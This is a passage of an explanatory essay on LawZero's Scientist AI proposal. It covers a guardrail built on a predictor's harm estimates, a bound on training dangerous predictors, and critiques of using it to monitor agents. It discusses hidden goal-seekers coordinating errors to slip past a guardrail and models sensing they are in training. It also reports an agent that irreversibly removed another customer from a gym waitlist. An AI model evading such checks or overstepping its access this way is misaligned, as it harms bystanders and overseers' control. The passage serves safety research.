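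Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 100,000 scores about 2.3, the same as one that raises the chance of a common harm from 1 to 9 percent.

Small increases can add up, though. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system releases a thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.009. The guardrail would allow each answer, but if the increases added, the log-odds would rise by 9 and the odds of harm would grow about 8,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the ideal posterior, behind this guardrail, would keep the total within an acceptable limit, and they say that developers must check this for each use. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true when a doctor needs to know a dose in an emergency.

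### The safety bound

Training that rewards only accuracy could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answered. In principle, enough computing power would bring the predictor close enough to the ideal posterior to be just as safe. Their main theorem is about the imperfect predictors that training produces before then.

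Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers set the network's parameters at random, as they do at the start of training. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases this share within any band. Then at every step of training,

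$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C\,R$$

In an invented example, if at most one in a billion predictors at each level of loss is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. In general, if the dangerous share at each level is at most *R* before training, and training multiplies it by at most *C*, the share afterwards is at most *CR*. The overall chance is an average of these shares, so it can't exceed *CR* either.

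The bound is correct, but how reassuring it is depends on the values of *R* and *C*. If training always produced a dangerous predictor, *C* would be at least a billion in this example, and the bound would allow a probability of 1. Nobody has measured *R* or *C*, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither is directly computable in practice. Randomly set networks almost never predict well, so ordinary sampling would reveal little about *R* at the low losses that matter most. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is tiny by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

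The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

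$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not require independence. But one network's mistakes are often far from independent. A predictor that had learned a single false rule, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", might make nearly all 10,000 mistakes together. If one predictor in 10,000 had learned the rule, *R* would be at least about one in 10,000. There is some reason to expect this, because a single "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o affected its answers on many subjects. According to an appendix to the paper, the argument weakens if the network can vary widely in the harmful direction without much effect on its loss.

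The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors, so it could make them more common only by coincidence. This rules out the most obvious cause, but not others. For example, training might favour simple rules, and a rule that overlooks some kind of harm is often simpler than one that recognises it.

### Hidden goals, hidden knowledge and impossible sums

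The bound applies equally whether a dangerous predictor contains an inner goal-seeker or is merely mistaken. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Bengio and colleagues answer the worry about goal-seekers by counting errors. To achieve anything, a goal-seeker would need the guardrail to underestimate harm repeatedly, and few predictors at any given loss make errors in that pattern. They also require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, so that such errors raise the loss. Their argument avoids guessing what a goal-seeker would believe about itself. However, a goal-seeker is a single cause that could produce thousands of coordinated errors, so the argument depends on how rare goal-seekers are, and counting errors as if they were independent can't establish how rare they are.

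A network might also represent information internally that its answers do not reflect. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The explainer partly addresses it when the system reasons slowly. It generates intermediate statements in ordinary language, the predictor gives each a probability, and the system computes the final answer from those probabilities. If the predictor represented the pill's effect on the liver but gave a high probability to the pill being safe, it would also have to misjudge statements such as "the pill raises enzyme levels". Those misjudgments would conflict with the blood tests and raise its loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the network can't express in words might stay hidden. The system can also answer quickly, without the explainer, and those answers have no chain of statements to inspect.

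The exact posterior can't be computed in practice, and the accuracy results apply as computing power grows without limit, assuming the network converges. The authors reply that approximation errors call for wide safety margins and for withholding answers more often, but don't give the predictor a reason to steer events. This is right about motives, but a guardrail that blocks answers whenever the predictor is unsure will block many answers to hard questions that people would want.

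### Outside the argument

The paper limits its claims to harm that comes from misalignment in the predictor. It leaves out:

- misuse by people who put an honest predictor to harmful purposes
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- attacks through hostile questions or doctored data
- agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors interacting
- the choice of which harms the guardrail should guard against
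- a finished method for rewriting sources, for which the paper gives only requirements

The definition of a dangerous predictor leaves out honest mistakes. It uses the posterior's estimate of harm, so a hazard that the data give no sign of does not count. A predictor trained on Roman records with no hint that lead damages the mind could have approved lead pipes and still counted as safe under this definition.

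The lack of a method for rewriting the data is a more immediate problem, because every later stage uses the rewritten data. Software would have to process an enormous amount of text and correctly distinguish measurements from mere reports of them. Bengio and colleagues would have it treat most sources as reports, which is cautious but leaves the predictor with fewer established facts to learn from.

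### Money and results so far

LawZero grew out of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. It was incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It launched the next month with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, or about US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. In July, Nvidia had donated computing resources that LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

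The results so far are theoretical. The mid-2026 paper reports no experiments, and in late November 2026 LawZero's research page did not list a trained Scientist AI predictor. The page did list an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of the tested types of disturbance during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training. The experiment is relevant to inner goal-seekers that behave differently after release, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

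The design calls for training a predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adapting one with rewritten data and the new training objective would be a cheaper experiment that could provide early evidence about safety and accuracy. A good result would support keeping claims apart from facts, but it would provide much less evidence about *R* and *C*.

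### Using the predictor to check agents

LawZero expects Scientist AI to help with scientific discoveries and to supervise agents. The press has focused on supervision, and Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a system that would watch, judge and block other models. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The surrounding program compares these estimates with preset limits, then allows the patch, asks for human approval or blocks it. Lu and Bengio present this as one layer of protection, alongside independent monitoring and limits on what agents can access.

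They also recount a case that shows how much a guardrail depends on its list of harms. An Australian asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place, so it removed the person at the front of the queue and could not undo this. A predictor would probably have foreseen that the other customer would lose their place, but a guardrail meant only to prevent catastrophes would have allowed the action.

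*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the Scientist AI paper's proposal to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. It argues, based on its theorems, that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful system. The Scientist AI paper accepts that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it checks. The critique questions why anyone would then use the untrusted system, since the trusted one would be about as capable and probably cost about as much to run.

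One possible answer is that agents already exist and people want to use them, so a trustworthy check on agents would be valuable even if it were a poor substitute for them. Another is that proposing good actions and predicting their effects are different skills, and practice at acting may mainly improve the first. In either case, the guardrail still has to keep up with the agents it checks. If reinforcement learning makes agents more capable than the best pure predictor, the check will be weakest for the agents that most need it.

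How people connect the forecasts to the agent also matters. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a different system, SafePred, which gives its forecasts to the agent as advice. In one case, an agent handling an appeal to restore a video received a risk score of zero, took this as a sign that it had met all the procedural conditions, and went ahead with its original plan. Radiologists in the screening experiments seem to have made a similar mistake when they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. In the Scientist AI design, ordinary code applies the limit, which should prevent the agent from overruling a warning, but people could still read too much into a low score.

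Scientist AI fits the original proposal well when it is used to help scientists, because people read its answers and decide what to do. It does not fit when it is used as a guardrail, because its output goes to a program that permits or blocks an action, often before any person has seen it. The channel premise is then false, as it is for the laboratory script that orders every compound scoring above 0.8. The predictor also takes over the reviewer's job, leaving people to review only the limits and the cases it refers to them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. A scaffold that repeatedly proposes actions and carries out those that pass is close to the "master" program Tallinn described in 2011, with a safety check added at each step.

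The change makes the proposal easier to adopt because it no longer requires everyone to give up agents. Developers would still have to install the guardrail and put up with its refusals. But an automated check could take seconds where a human reviewer takes an hour, so developers should feel much less pressure to remove it to save time than to remove a human reviewer. They could still feel just as much pressure to raise its threshold for blocking actions, since every blocked action is something a customer wanted done.
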